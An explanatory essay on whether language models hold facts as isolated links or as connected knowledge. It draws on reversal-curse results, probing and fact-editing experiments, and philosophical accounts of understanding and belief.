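# Fragmented versus integrated factual knowledge in language models

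## What it means for a model's facts to be connected

Assistants built on language models can state facts about a wide range of people, places and works, yet fail to answer some questions that seem to require only a fact they have just stated. In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) found that GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, could name Tom Cruise's mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer, but could not name Tom Cruise when asked for Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son. They interpreted this as an example of the "reversal curse", in which a model trained on "A is B" fails to answer the question that runs from B to A.

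Knowledge is *integrated* when learning, using or changing one fact has the right effects on related facts. It is *fragmented* when a model holds it in parts that work separately but do not reliably affect one another. The difference matters when judging whether a model understands a subject, because many philosophers take understanding to be a grasp of how the subject's facts bear on one another. Integration is a matter of degree, and a model could well have integrated knowledge of capital cities but fragmented knowledge of film directors.

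### How a model holds a fact

Text enters a model as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Keller and Eisenmann (2026), in *Understanding Large Language Models*, give the example of "unhappiness", which a common tokenizer splits into "un", "h" and "appiness". During training, the model receives vast amounts of text and predicts the next token at each position. An automatic procedure then adjusts the model's *weights*, the billions of numbers that hold what it has learned, to make the actual next token more probable. Nobody builds a table of facts into the model. If it completes "The capital of Ireland is" with "Dublin", it does so because weights that favour "Dublin" led to better predictions during training.

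To process a text, the model turns each token into a list of numbers and revises that list layer by layer. The list at one layer for one position is a *hidden state*. Wang, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge Mechanisms in Large Language Models*, write the work of one layer, in simplified form, as

$$h_{l+1} = h_l + \text{MLP}\left(h_l + \text{Attention}(h_l)\right)$$

where $h_l$ is the hidden state at layer $l$, attention brings in information from other positions in the text, and the MLP (a small network inside the layer) transforms the result at each position. Keller and Eisenmann illustrate the effect with the word "bat", whose list may start out with features of both sport and animals and lose the animal ones if "baseball" stands earlier in the text. From the last hidden state the model computes the probabilities of the next token.

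The *context* is the text a model can read as it answers, including the question, any document the user has pasted in and what the model has written so far. A fact can reach an answer from the weights or from the context, and the route matters. Berglund and colleagues note that GPT-4 can infer "B is A" when "A is B" is in its context. *Written reasoning*, the intermediate steps that many current models produce before they answer, moves facts from the weights into the context, where later steps can use them. *Fine-tuning* is further training of an already trained model on a smaller set of texts. Developers use it to turn a program that continues text into an assistant, and experimenters use it to put new facts into the weights.

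A *fact* here has a subject, a relation and an object, as in "Tom Cruise, mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer". Real sentences are often messier. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David et al., 2026) draws its facts from Wikipedia, allows complex relations, and treats whichever entity comes first in the source text as the subject. Although the order doesn't affect whether a fact is true, it may greatly affect what a model learns, because the model is trained to predict later words from earlier ones.

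### The Salt Road example

Suppose an experimenter fine-tunes a model on the sentence "Mara Ellison directed *The Salt Road*". The director and the film are both invented, so the fact cannot have been in the model's earlier training data. Berglund and colleagues invented people for the same reason, such as Daphne Barrington, who directed "A Journey Through Time". Suppose the model has also learned from a separate document that Mara Ellison was born in Tromsø. When the experimenter asks "Which film did Mara Ellison direct?", the model answers correctly. This shows little, because the question follows the training sentence almost word for word. Four other questions test whether the fact is connected to anything.

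| Test | Question | Right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Reversed question | Who directed *The Salt Road*? | Mara Ellison |
| Reworded question | What is the title of the picture that Mara Ellison made as director? | *The Salt Road* |
| Two-hop question | Where was the director of *The Salt Road* born? | Tromsø |
| Question after an edit | The same, once the experimenter has changed the film's director to Jonas Veld, whom the model already links to Ghent as his birthplace | Ghent |

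Answering the two-hop question requires two facts joined by a *bridge entity*, Mara Ellison, whose name does not appear in the question. Because the question starts from the film, a model that cannot get from the film to its director fails at the first step, and its failure is not evidence about whether it can combine facts. A fair test therefore first checks that the model can answer each single question in the direction the two-hop question requires.

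When one fact changes, the changes that should follow in other answers are called *ripple effects*. After the edit makes Jonas Veld the director, the model should give the birthplace of the film's director as Ghent instead of Tromsø, and it should answer "Which film did Jonas Veld direct?" with *The Salt Road*. It should still give Mara Ellison's birthplace as Tromsø. An edit that changed her birthplace to Ghent would count against integration as much as one that left the director's birthplace as Tromsø.

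### Answers, changes and hidden states

Most of what we know about these issues comes from asking models questions and grading their answers. Wang and colleagues define a model as having mastered a piece of knowledge if it correctly fills in the missing key term in a statement. This method takes few resources and works even on models whose weights are private. But a model can answer correctly for different reasons. Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) point out in *Physics of Language Models* that a model trained on internet text may give Lincoln's birthplace because it extracted the fact from a biography, or because its training text included that exact question and answer. A model can also guess correctly. In the invented biographies used in their experiments, always choosing the most common answer gets the first token of a person's work city right 14.8% of the time, because many of the employers are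 in New York.

Wrong answers are also hard to interpret. Berglund and colleagues warn that GPT-4's fine-tuning may have discouraged it from giving out information about individuals, which would lower its score on questions about celebrities' parents regardless of what its weights contain. To check this, they also tested models without such fine-tuning. They add that training rewards a model for predicting what people would write, so a model could in principle have inferred the reversed fact and still not produce it. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on models' internal workings by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), observes that even models with identical answers may compute them quite differently, one by a general method and the other by a brittle shortcut.

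An experimenter can instead change something and see what else changes, which gives causal evidence that observing answers alone cannot. *Knowledge editing* changes a chosen fact by altering the weights or supplying text. Researchers who edit the weights often first look for where to intervene, for example by causal tracing. They run the model normally, run it again with noise that spoils the answer, and then restore the clean hidden states piece by piece until the right answer returns. Methods such as ROME then rewrite weights at the layers that mattered most.

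An editing test can still mislead. Barez and colleagues stress that a model may store the same information in many components, and that a component with a strong effect may be only a small part of the mechanism. After the edit, for example, the model might name Jonas Veld as the director of *The Salt Road* but still give Tromsø as the director's birthplace. Perhaps the model never linked the director to the birthplace, or perhaps the edit changed one route to the fact while the two-hop question used another. Supplying the new director in the context leaves the weights unchanged, but the test then measures how the model uses what it is reading rather than what it has learned.

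The remaining source of evidence is the hidden states themselves. A *probe* is a simple classifier or regression that a researcher trains to read some property off them, a method whose promises and limits Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, reviewed. A linear probe has the form

$$\hat{y} = g(Wh + b)$$

where $h$ is a hidden state, $W$ and $b$ are numbers the probe learns from labelled examples, and $g$ converts the result into a prediction. For the film example, a researcher could collect the hidden state at the last token of each of several thousand film titles, label each one with the birthplace of the film's director, train the probe on some of the films and test it on the rest. If it succeeds on films it has not seen, the birthplace is readable from the title alone, before anyone has asked about it.

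The probe might have succeeded by picking up the language of the title, which correlates with where directors come from, even if the model has not connected the film to the birthplace. One safeguard is a control task, in which the researcher gives the inputs random labels and trains a second probe on those. The accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task, called the probe's *selectivity*, shows how much of the success comes from the hidden states rather than from the probe's own capacity to fit arbitrary labels. Selectivity does not rule out a correlate such as language or show that the model uses the information. *What do your logits know?* (2026) calls the distinction between available information and causal use well established, and Barez and colleagues mention that hidden states can carry information left over from earlier processing that no later step uses.

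A failed probe also doesn't prove that a model lacks the information being probed for. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) describes a case in which a non-linear probe recovered the grammatical structure of sentences more accurately than comparable linear probes in several languages, so the structure was present in a form that the linear probes read poorly. But a flexible enough probe may work out the property for itself instead of reading it from the model.

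The stronger studies therefore combine reading with intervening. In *amnesic probing*, researchers take the direction $w$ along which a probe reads a property and remove it from the hidden state:

$$\tilde{h} = h - \frac{h^\top w}{\|w\|^2}\, w$$

If the model then does worse on the two-hop question, that is evidence that it was relying on the property, provided the removal did not damage something else. If nothing changes, the model may have had a second copy of the property.

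### Storage, recall and use

"The model knows that Mara Ellison directed *The Salt Road*" can mean that the fact is stored in the weights, that the model gives it in answer to a particular question, or that the model uses it when working out something else. People often conflate these claims when they argue about model knowledge, but experiments have shown that some can be true when others are false.

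Allen-Zhu and Li tested whether a model that has memorised a fact can also answer questions about it. They trained small models from scratch on biographies of 100,000 invented people, each with six attributes such as birth city, university and employer. They then fine-tuned the models on questions about half of the people and tested them on the other half. With one biography per person, the model memorised the text almost perfectly, predicting the first token of each attribute with over 99% accuracy. But it answered only 9.7% of the questions about the held-out people correctly, and most of those correct answers were birth dates, which always came right after the name. With five biographies per person, varied in wording and sentence order, accuracy on these questions rose to 96.6%.

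Probes suggested that this happened because the single-biography model had tied the employer to the sentences leading up to it. A probe could predict the employer only about 2% of the time until the position just before the employer appeared in the text. In the model with varied biographies, a probe could read all six attributes almost perfectly right after the person's name. The 9.7% result shows that a model can recite a fact on cue and still be unable to answer a plain question about it. But these were tiny models trained on artificial text, and the internet repeats well-known facts in many wordings, so the figure doesn't estimate how commercial models behave.

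Calderon and colleagues tested the distinction in 13 larger models, using 2,150 facts from Wikipedia and looking only at the models' answers. They gave each model the original passage up to the point where the fact's object appears, and counted the fact as stored if the model could supply it by either completing the sentence or answering a question placed after the passage. The model succeeded at a task if most of its gradable responses, out of eight, were correct. They counted a fact as known only if the model passed four other questions without the passage, consisting of a direct question and a reversed one, each phrased two ways. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, then among the strongest models, had stored 95–98% of the facts but failed to recall roughly a quarter to a third without written reasoning.

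Part of that gap comes from the definitions, since one success with heavy prompting is much easier to achieve than four without it. The definitions also treat answering the reversed question as part of knowing a fact, which is disputed. Under these definitions, a model that cannot say who directed *The Salt Road* has a recall problem. Someone who regards the two directions as separate things to learn would call the same failure a missing connection.

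Use is harder to establish than storage or recall. Keller and Eisenmann recount an analysis of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku in which researchers traced the internal steps behind a question about the capital of the state that contains Dallas. The model first identified the state as Texas, then used that result to reach Austin. The correct answer alone would not have revealed these steps. If a review in the training text had mentioned "the Tromsø-born director of *The Salt Road*", a model could answer the two-hop question without identifying the director as Mara Ellison. A model may also answer both single questions correctly but fail to combine the answers.

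Whether a model's facts are connected doesn't depend on where in the network they are stored. Wang and colleagues contrast two hypotheses, that knowledge lies in particular regions of a model and that it lies in the connections between components. The second doesn't imply that facts are integrated, because a fact spread over many components may have no effect on related facts. Facts that each occupy one small region may also work together if later layers combine them.

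### Four views

Four views compete to explain the successes and failures on these tests:

- A model stores facts as separate entries, and where it gives the right answer to a related question, it usually has another entry that covers it.
- Training builds connected representations of a domain, in which films, directors and birthplaces have their places relative to one another, and the failures are local gaps or faults of the test.
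- The weights hold facts more or less separately, and the model connects them at the moment of use, within its layers or in written reasoning.
- Human knowledge is fragmented too, so failures of this sort do not by themselves mark models off from people whom everyone credits with understanding.

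## What holistic accounts of understanding require

Whether disconnected facts count against a model's understanding depends on what it takes to understand a subject. In *An Anatomy of Understanding*, Elgin (2023) distinguishes *propositional* understanding, which a single sentence can express, from *objectual* understanding, which is understanding of a topic. Suppose the money for the film *The Salt Road* ran out before the last act, so the crew shot that act in a studio. Someone could know both facts without noticing that the first explains the second. That person would know facts about how the film was made but understand its making poorly.

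According to the philosopher Jonathan Kvanvig (2003), this person lacks a grasp of how the items in a large body of information explain one another or otherwise cohere, including through logical and probabilistic relations. Elgin's *Education and the Advancement of Understanding* (1999) also calls understanding holistic, and says it depends on how a person's commitments, including methods, standards and categories, fit together into a system whose parts support one another. Elgin finds E. D. Hirsch's list of facts that every fourth grader should know "slightly silly", and many tests of model knowledge are similar lists.

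Elgin doesn't require every commitment to be true. In *Understanding and The Facts* (2007), she points out that science uses idealisations and models that are strictly false. Physicists, for example, understand gases partly through a model in which molecules take up no space. If she is right, a false answer from a language model need not count against its understanding, provided the falsehood is a useful simplification that fits with the rest of what the language model says.

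### Kelp's ideal of connected knowledge

In *Understanding Phenomena*, Kelp (2015) says that someone understands a phenomenon maximally if they know its *full account* and their knowledge is as well connected as it can be. The full account consists of the truths that describe the phenomenon and the truths about its place among other things. For Earth, these include its size and composition, and its movement around the sun. Other people understand the phenomenon better the closer they come to maximal understanding, and Kelp sets no minimum.

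Kelp uses "connected" to mean that some of a person's beliefs rest on others in the right way. His example is someone who knows four things about a litmus test: a sample turned blue litmus paper red; acids, and only acids, do this; the sample is an acid; and the paper turned red because the sample is an acid. We would normally say that this person understands the event fairly well. But suppose they heard each fact from a different informant in a different language and have not yet put the four together. Kelp judges that they have little or no understanding, although they know the same four facts. He doubts that learning more facts would help, even facts about which of the four support which, because the person could hold these in isolation too. They need to base their belief that the sample is an acid on the colour change and the rule about acids.

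For this reason, training a model on more sentences may not connect its facts. Each new sentence could become one more isolated item, like the stray mention of a "Tromsø-born director" that lets a model answer the two-hop question correctly without identifying Mara Ellison.

Philosophers disagree about whether grasping connections is a matter of having a stable arrangement of beliefs or an ability. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding in Epistemology* covers several rival accounts, including understanding as a skill, as knowledge of causes and as well-connected knowledge. Daniel Wilkenfeld holds that to understand something is to have a mental representation of it that one could modify slightly to draw useful inferences. Kelp objects by imagining a being that knows everything, including what follows from what, but cannot draw inferences. The being has nothing left to infer,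 and Kelp thinks it understands everything.

The reply seems to me-less plausible for ordinary knowers, who have gaps to fill.

A model that can't immediately state the director's birthplace might still be able to work it out, which is better than having no answer. *Explicating objectual understanding* takes this side, equating grasping a theory with being able to use it. The dispute affects how to score a model that reaches Tromsø only after writing down Mara Ellison's name, since the model could be using its understanding in that step or making up for a lack of it.

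### Quine and Davidson on belief

W. V. Quine's holism, which he set out in 1951, is about evidence. Kim and Thorne (2024) summarise it in *Epistemology of Language Models* as the view that no statement is tested alone. A scientist derives a prediction from a theory together with background assumptions, so a failed prediction shows only that at least one of these is wrong. Quine pictured beliefs as a web, with logic, mathematics, common sense and established science at the core, where many other beliefs depend on them, and particular observations at the edge. People prefer to revise beliefs at the edge. When Newton's laws failed to predict the orbit of Uranus precisely, astronomers kept the laws and supposed that another planet was pulling on Uranus, which led them to Neptune.

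Donald Davidson, a holist about belief, claimed that a belief has its content only in relation to other beliefs. To believe that Mara Ellison directed *The Salt Road*, for example, one presumably has to believe that *The Salt Road* is a film and that directors make films. Someone with no such beliefs could repeat the sentence without believing it. This requirement is probably weaker than Kelp's or Kvanvig's, because a few related beliefs may give a belief its content and still leave a person far from understanding how the film was made.

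### Two models compared

Suppose an examiner tests two models on ten facts about the making of *The Salt Road*, then asks 20 linking questions, each requiring two of the facts. Model A gets all ten facts right but answers only 2 of the linking questions. Model B gets eight facts right and answers 18 linking questions, failing only the two that depend on facts it missed.

A is ahead on a test of single facts, 10 to 8. On Kvanvig's and Elgin's accounts B is ahead, because A has little more than a list of facts. But Kvanvig has a large body of information in mind, and ten facts about one film may be too few for either model to qualify. The kind of question also matters, because "Where was the director born?" only requires chaining two facts, while "Why does the last act look unlike the rest?" requires an explanation. If all 20 questions only require chaining, B's score is not evidence that it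 grasps explanations.

Kelp gives no formula for degrees of understanding, but his litmus case helps in choosing one. Let $b$ be the share of the facts that a model knows and $c$ the share of the links it has in place, with the linking questions as a rough measure of $c$. A plain average of the two would give 0.5 to someone who knew every fact and had no links, which is too high for a person with little or no understanding. A product avoids this:

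$$U = b \times c$$

Model A then scores $1.0 \times 0.1 = 0.10$ and model B scores $0.8 \times 0.9 = 0.72$. B also has the higher plain average, 0.85 compared with 0.55.

The result could change if some links matter more than others. Suppose the two linking questions A answers are the two that B misses, and both concern why the money ran out, which explains most of what happened afterwards. If each of these counts ten times as much as any other question, A leads on links by 20 to 18. Ranking models by their connections therefore requires a view about which connections are central to the subject.

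Quine's holism does not rank the two models here, because the examiner has not yet asked either one to give up a belief. Davidson's holism casts doubt on the claim that model A knows ten facts. If A can complete "Mara Ellison directed" with the right title but can do almost nothing else with the fact, it may not believe the fact at all.

Kelp holds that B understands the making of the film outright if it knows enough to perform the task the speaker has in mind, so none of these scores settles the question alone. In an example he takes from Wilkenfeld, primary school teachers might say that a pupil understands the geography of Scotland, but a committee hiring a geography professor would not. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Plato and Aristotle reserved *episteme*, a term some scholars translate as understanding, for an exceptionally high achievement, while people today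 often ascribe understanding much more freely. Two people may agree on every test result and still disagree about whether a model understands chemistry, because they have different tasks in mind.

### One cause behind many answers

Model B might have memorised its 18 correct answers separately instead of deriving them from its eight facts, in which case its score would be little evidence that those facts are connected. In *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, Budding (2025) offers a way to tell these possibilities apart, using Martin Davies's 1990 account of tacit knowledge.

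Davies placed tacit knowledge between explicit knowledge and mere conformity to a rule. A program that consults a database entry for "Paris is the capital of France" has explicit knowledge of that fact. A system merely conforms to a rule if its answers match the rule, whatever produces them. A system has *tacit knowledge* of a rule if it contains no written statement of the rule but all the answers that the rule covers share a single internal cause.

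Budding explains the requirements with a small network that completes sentences about tourist attractions with "Paris" or "Berlin". Its inputs and outputs must have meaning, and they do. One internal structure, the *causal common factor*, must produce "Paris" for every sentence about the location of the Eiffel Tower, and another must produce "Berlin" for every sentence about the Brandenburg Gate. Sentences about the same attraction must also share some property that activates the right structure. A network that had memorised each sentence separately could give exactly the same answers. An experimenter can distinguish the two networks by changing the structure that produces an answer about the Eiffel Tower. In the network with common factors, all the answers about the tower change, while in the network that memorised, only one does.

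Davies thought that neural networks fail the last requirement. They represent "coffee" differently in "drinking coffee" and "a cup of coffee", so the inputs share no single property that could lead to the same cause. Budding proposes a weaker requirement, that similar inputs be represented by similar lists of numbers. This makes a common cause more likely but doesn't guarantee one, so she relies on experiments in which Kevin Meng and colleagues edited facts in GPT-J, an early model. When they changed the Eiffel Tower's location in the model, answers to reworded questions mostly changed too, and unrelated answers mostly stayed the same.

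She calls this evidence preliminary. Some edits failed to spread to related answers or affected unrelated ones. Later researchers also found that edits elsewhere in the network worked about as well, which casts doubt on whether the original method had located the cause. She also leaves open whether tacit knowledge is knowledge in any stronger sense.

Evidence about a single fact is also limited as evidence of understanding a subject. If a model's answers to different wordings of a question about the Eiffel Tower's location have a common cause, that shows the fact holds together, but not that it bears on other facts. One of Budding's examples does show an effect on a related answer. After an edit that moved the tower to Berlin, the model stated that one passes the Brandenburg Gate on the way there. To test model B similarly, the examiner could edit the film's director in the model. If six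 of the 18 questions depend on who directed the film, only those six answers should change.

### Consistency and closure

In *Defining Knowledge*, Fierro, Dhar and colleagues (2024) turned five philosophical definitions of knowledge into conditions that researchers could test in a model. One requires the model to have a justification for its belief, another requires it to have formed the belief only out of regard for truth, and a third requires it to hold the belief in a "knowledge bank". Under the other two, whether a model knows one fact depends on what else it believes.

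The stricter of these comes from Crispin Sartwell, who defines knowledge as true belief but adds that "no belief stands in isolation". Fierro and colleagues express this with a strong form of belief. Writing $B(p)$ for "the model believes $p$", they require

$$B^+(p) \iff B(p) \,\wedge\, \forall q\,[(p \Rightarrow q) \rightarrow B(q)] \,\wedge\, \neg\exists q\,[B(q) \wedge (q \Rightarrow \neg p)]$$

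The middle condition is *closure under implication*, which requires the model to believe everything that follows from $p$. The last is *consistency*, which requires it to believe nothing that implies $p$ is false. A definition drawn from J. L. Austin relaxes both. The model only has to probably meet them, and only for propositions relevant to the fact or the task.

They tried the definitions on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta. It answered that platypuses are mammals, have fur and lay eggs, but also that mammals do not lay eggs. The two answers about eggs imply that platypuses are not mammals, so under Sartwell's definition the model does not know that they are. Under Austin's definition it does, because "mammals do not lay eggs" is true in most cases. I think the example shows that Sartwell's definition is harsh, since plenty of zoologists would say in conversation that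 mammals don't lay eggs.

People can't achieve full closure either, because anyone who accepts the axioms of arithmetic would have to believe every theorem. Some philosophers also hold that human belief is normally fragmented. Model A meets neither definition for most of its facts. Model B meets Sartwell's only if it believes every consequence of what it knows, but it could meet Austin's if the 20 linking questions cover what is relevant.

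Fierro and colleagues also surveyed 105 people, about half of them philosophers and over a third computer scientists. Among the philosophers, 49% disagreed with the true-belief definition and 60% with Austin's, while 62% agreed with the one based on intellectual virtue. These answers may not amount to a rejection of holistic conditions, because the survey did not explain closure to respondents, and Fierro and colleagues suspect that the word "useful" in their statement of Austin's definition misled some people. The answers about models are easier to interpret. Asked whether language models know anything now, 54% of the philosophers said no and 11% said yes. Asked whether they could in theory, 33% said no and 24% said yes. Among the computer scientists, 34% said that models know things now and 55% that they could in theory.

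### An early test of Quine's web

Kim and Thorne tested whether models protect core beliefs the way Quine described. They took general facts from a collection of school science, used GPT-3.5 to generate observations that conflicted with them, and filtered the results by hand, leaving 1,709 items. In one observation, a young amphibian lives on land instead of in water.

In the *abduction* task, the model chose between two explanations of the observation. One flatly denied the general fact ("Young amphibians do not live in water") and the other left it alone, for example by suggesting that food or shelter had drawn the animal onto land. In the *revision* task, the model chose which of two statements to revise, the general fact or a statement that nothing unusual was going on. In *argument generation*, it received the fact and the observation and wrote its own conclusion. Kim and Thorne counted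 how often each of nine models spared the core fact. Five of the nine show the range:

| Model | Abduction | Revision | Argument generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flan-T5-Base | 61.0% | 81.3% | 6.0% |
| Flan-T5-XXL | 83.1% | 7.1% | 9.9% |
| Llama2-7b-chat | 62.1% | 47.6% | 51.8% |
| Phi-2 | 90.9% | 62.0% | 17.0% |
| GPT-4 | 79.5% | 15.6% | 32.5% |

All nine models kept the core fact in most abduction items, but most of them kept it much less often in the other tasks. When told of an observation that the kidney is not in the abdomen, GPT-4 favored revising the statement that the kidney is in the abdomen over revising the statement that the observation contained no mistake.

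The abduction scores may overstate the models' ability. The option that denied the core fact was a sweeping generalisation from a single case, so a model could reject it for that reason without giving core beliefs any special status. The revision scores may understate the models' ability, because the model had to recognise that revising "there is no mistake" means supposing that there is one. In the Flan-T5 family, the largest model did better than the smallest at abduction but far worse at revision, which is hard to explain if both tasks measure the same web of belief. In argument generation, some of the answers that counted against the models were sensible. For example, given magnetic cardboard and the claim that cardboard is always nonmagnetic, it is correct to conclude that the claim is false.

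Ten people took part for comparison, five on each of the two choice tasks. All five on the abduction task kept the core fact in most items, but only three of the five on the revision task did. The other two still kept it more often than the language models did, according to Kim and Thorne. Kim and Thorne also fine-tuned GPT-2 on direct denials of general science and of ordinary facts, and both were about equally easy to overturn. This is more direct evidence about which facts are hard to change in a model's weights, though GPT-2 was small and old even then. All the models in the study date from 2023 or earlier, so the results are mostly of historical interest.

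### Coherence as a condition on belief

Some recent philosophy asks whether models are coherent enough to have beliefs. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, review four conditions that Daniel Herrmann and Benjamin Levinstein propose for an internal state to count as belief-like. The state must track the truth, cohere logically with other such states, be readable by the same method across different subjects, and guide what the model says. Levinstein and Herrmann also tested popular probes for whether a model takes a statement to be true. The probes did worse than chance on negations of the statements used in training. A model that took both a statement and its negation to be true would be incoherent, but the result may only show that the probes had picked up something other than truth.

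Simon Goldstein and Levinstein accept that models have internal representations, but they question whether models have stable beliefs, because a model's answers vary with the prompt. The same issue arises for a model's internal picture of a domain. Millière and Buckner count such a picture as a world model, in a minimal sense, if its structure matches the domain's and the model's success depends on the match. They leave open whether the picture must also be coherent as a whole.

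Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever use holism to argue that language models have beliefs and intentions. People routinely say that a language model answers questions, and they mean it literally. Answering a question requires beliefs and intentions, and these presuppose others, so any reason to say that the model answers is also a reason to credit it with the whole network. The argument's weakness is that a holist can also reason in the opposite direction. If model A names the film's director but can do nothing that knowing this fact should enable, the holist can just as well conclude that A lacks the network and so was not answering the question in the full sense.

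## The case that facts are stored as separate entries

A model stores facts as separate entries if training links particular cues to particular answers, and strengthening one link leaves the others roughly unchanged. Each fact doesn't need its own location in the network. On this view, a model that names *The Salt Road* when asked what Mara Ellison directed has a link from her name to the film. To answer who directed *The Salt Road*, the model needs another link, which it acquires only if other training sentences supply it.

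### Feed-forward layers as a memory

The MLP in each layer, also called the feed-forward layer, looks a good deal like a lookup table. Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, wrote its output, leaving out a constant term, as

$$\text{FF}(x) = \sum_i f(x \cdot k_i)\, v_i$$

where $x$ is the list of numbers entering the layer, each $k_i$ is a *key*, each $v_i$ is the *value* paired with it, and $f$ turns negative matches into zero. The better $x$ matches a key, the more of that key's value the layer adds to its output. These layers hold about two-thirds of a typical model's weights, so they are an obvious place to look for facts.

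Geva and colleagues studied what the keys respond to by sampling 160 of them from a 16-layer model and showing graduate students the 25 text fragments that activated each key most. The students found at least one pattern for every key. One key responded to fragments ending in a time range, another to text about television shows. In the upper layers, the values tended to favour words that come after the key's pattern. A value's top word matched the next word in its key's best fragment for up to 3.5% of pairs, which is low but far above the 0.0004% expected by chance.

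However, these pairs are not facts. A pattern such as "text about television shows" is much broader than any one fact, and a typical input activated between 10% and 50% of the 4,096 pairs in a layer. In at least about 68% of cases, the layer's top word differed from the top word of every single pair in it. The layer's prediction usually combines hundreds of small contributions. Researchers still use the key-value reading, and *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) compares it with a newer tool for breaking hidden states into readable features.

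Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, linked the lookup to particular facts. They applied causal tracing to 1,000 statements, such as "The Space Needle is in Seattle", in GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion weights. Adding noise to the subject's name lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring one hidden state, at the last token of the name in layer 15, recovered 8.7 points. At that token, the MLPs' contributions had a much larger effect than attention's (6.6 points at their peak, against 1.6). Meng and colleagues inferred that the middle-layer MLPs retrieve stored information about a subject at the last token of its name, and that attention later carries the result to the end of the sentence.

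Their editing method, ROME, puts this idea to work. It treats one weight matrix $W$ as a store that turns keys into values, and inserts a new pair $(k_*, v_*)$ with

$$\hat{W} = W + \Lambda\,(C^{-1}k_*)^\top$$

Here $k_*$ represents the subject, $v_*$ is a value that makes the model produce the new object, and $C$ summarises the keys already in use. $\Lambda$ is proportional to $v_* - Wk_*$, the gap between the wanted value and the current one. The formula makes $\hat{W}k_*$ equal $v_*$ exactly and changes the outputs for the other keys as little as possible.

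Meng and colleagues tested ROME on 7,500 false statements, one at a time. The edited model gave the new object a higher probability than the old one for essentially all the statements and for 96.4% of rewordings. For similar subjects that the edit should have left alone, it gave the true object the higher probability 75.4% of the time, compared with 78.1% before the edit. Each edit also worked in only one direction, so changing both "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle" and the same statement with the landmark last took two edits. This is close to what the separate-entries view predicts, except that an entry evidently covers many wordings of a fact.

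Later work has made the location less certain. *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (2022) traced recall in GPT-J to several MLP layers. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) notes that researchers restore a block of adjacent layers at once, ten in its example, so a trace can at best identify a region. It also reports surprising differences between localization and editing, which fits Budding's observation that edits elsewhere in the network worked about as well.

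Wang and colleagues describe a fuller account from 2023, in which the MLPs add information about the subject, information about the relation moves to the last position, and attention heads pick out the object. They also cite evidence that a model reuses parts of the same pathway for similar facts, such as people's birthplaces and the countries that cities are in. This weakens the idea that each fact is stored as a self-contained entry, but sharing a pathway doesn't make the facts depend on one another.

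### What training rewards

The training rule gives a reason to expect separate links. When a model trains on "Mara Ellison directed *The Salt Road*", the part of its error that concerns the title is

$$L = -\log p(\textit{The Salt Road} \mid \text{Mara Ellison directed})$$

Reducing $L$ makes the title more probable after the name. Because the name comes first in the sentence, no part of $L$ measures how well the model predicts the name from the title. Berglund and colleagues call the update "myopic". It may add information about the film to the model's representation of Mara Ellison. It would make sense to add information about her to the representation of the film at the same time, but the update depends only on how well the model predicts the film from her name.

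Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Theoretical Understanding of the 'Reversal Curse' via Training Dynamics*, made the argument exact for very small models. In the simplest case, a table $\Theta$ holds one number for each ordered pair of tokens, and $\Theta_{xy}$ is the model's score for $y$ as the next token after $x$. For a training example in which $y$ follows $x$,

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial \Theta_{xy}} = p(y \mid x) - 1 < 0, \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial \Theta_{yx}} = 0$$

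Training therefore raises the score from $x$ to $y$ but does not change the score from $y$ to $x$. Zhu and colleagues proved a similar asymmetry for less artificial cases, including one where the model sees many other pairs in both orders and could in principle have learned the general rule. They also showed that a model that learns "A leads to B" and "B leads to C" separately struggles to conclude directly that A leads to C.

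*Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) found some evidence of the same asymmetry in a large model with 52 billion weights. It estimated how much individual training texts contributed to the model's answers. Texts that mentioned the question's key phrase before the answer consistently had more influence than texts with the order flipped. For texts that paired English with Mandarin, swapping the two halves cut the influence at least tenfold.

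The argument depends on the training task. Some models learn by filling in blanks anywhere in a text. According to *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026), filling in A while B is visible strengthens the link from B to A. So one-way links come from next-token prediction rather than from neural networks in general.

A link can form even if training doesn't reward it. The table $\Theta$ stores the two directions as separate numbers by design, but in a full-sized model the name and the title pass through many of the same weights, so an update aimed at one direction can also change the other. Berglund and colleagues say that their argument does not rule out a model learning, over many facts, to store information about A and B symmetrically. The training argument explains why a model might succeed without learning to do this, because large collections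 of text mention famous facts in both orders, and each order can train its own link.

### Biographies memorised but out of reach

The biographies of Allen-Zhu and Li show how narrow a link can be. When a model had seen only one fixed biography per person, more capacity and more repetition did not help it answer questions. A model over five times larger, after 1,350 passes through the text, still failed on people held out of the fine-tuning. Changing the text did help:

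| Training data for each person | Correct answers about held-out people |
|---|---|
| One biography, fixed order | 9.7% |
| Five wordings, fixed order | 41% |
| One wording, sentences in five random orders | 70% |
| Five wordings, sentences shuffled | 96.6% |
| One biography, fixed order, with questions about other people mixed in from the start | 86.6% |

Shuffling works because it breaks up false cues. In another dataset, Allen-Zhu and Li always put the birth date before the birth city, although they had chosen both at random. Probes then read the city much more accurately once the date had appeared. The model had partly learned to link the city to the date instead of the person. Training a model to fill in blanks instead of predicting the next token did not fix this. Such a model linked "Bellevue" to the neighbouring "WA" and could rarely produce the city from the person's name.

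One of their results is hard to reconcile with a strict version of the view that facts are stored as separate entries. They took 100,000 people with one biography each and added another 100,000 "celebrities" with five varied biographies each. They then fine-tuned the model on questions about the celebrities only. Accuracy on the first group rose from 4.4% to 86.8%, though that group's biographies had not changed. If training stored each fact in isolation, text about other people could not have made it easier to retrieve. Ordinary books and encyclopedia text did not have this effect, so the model probably learned from the celebrity biographies to connect the facts in a biography with the person's name.

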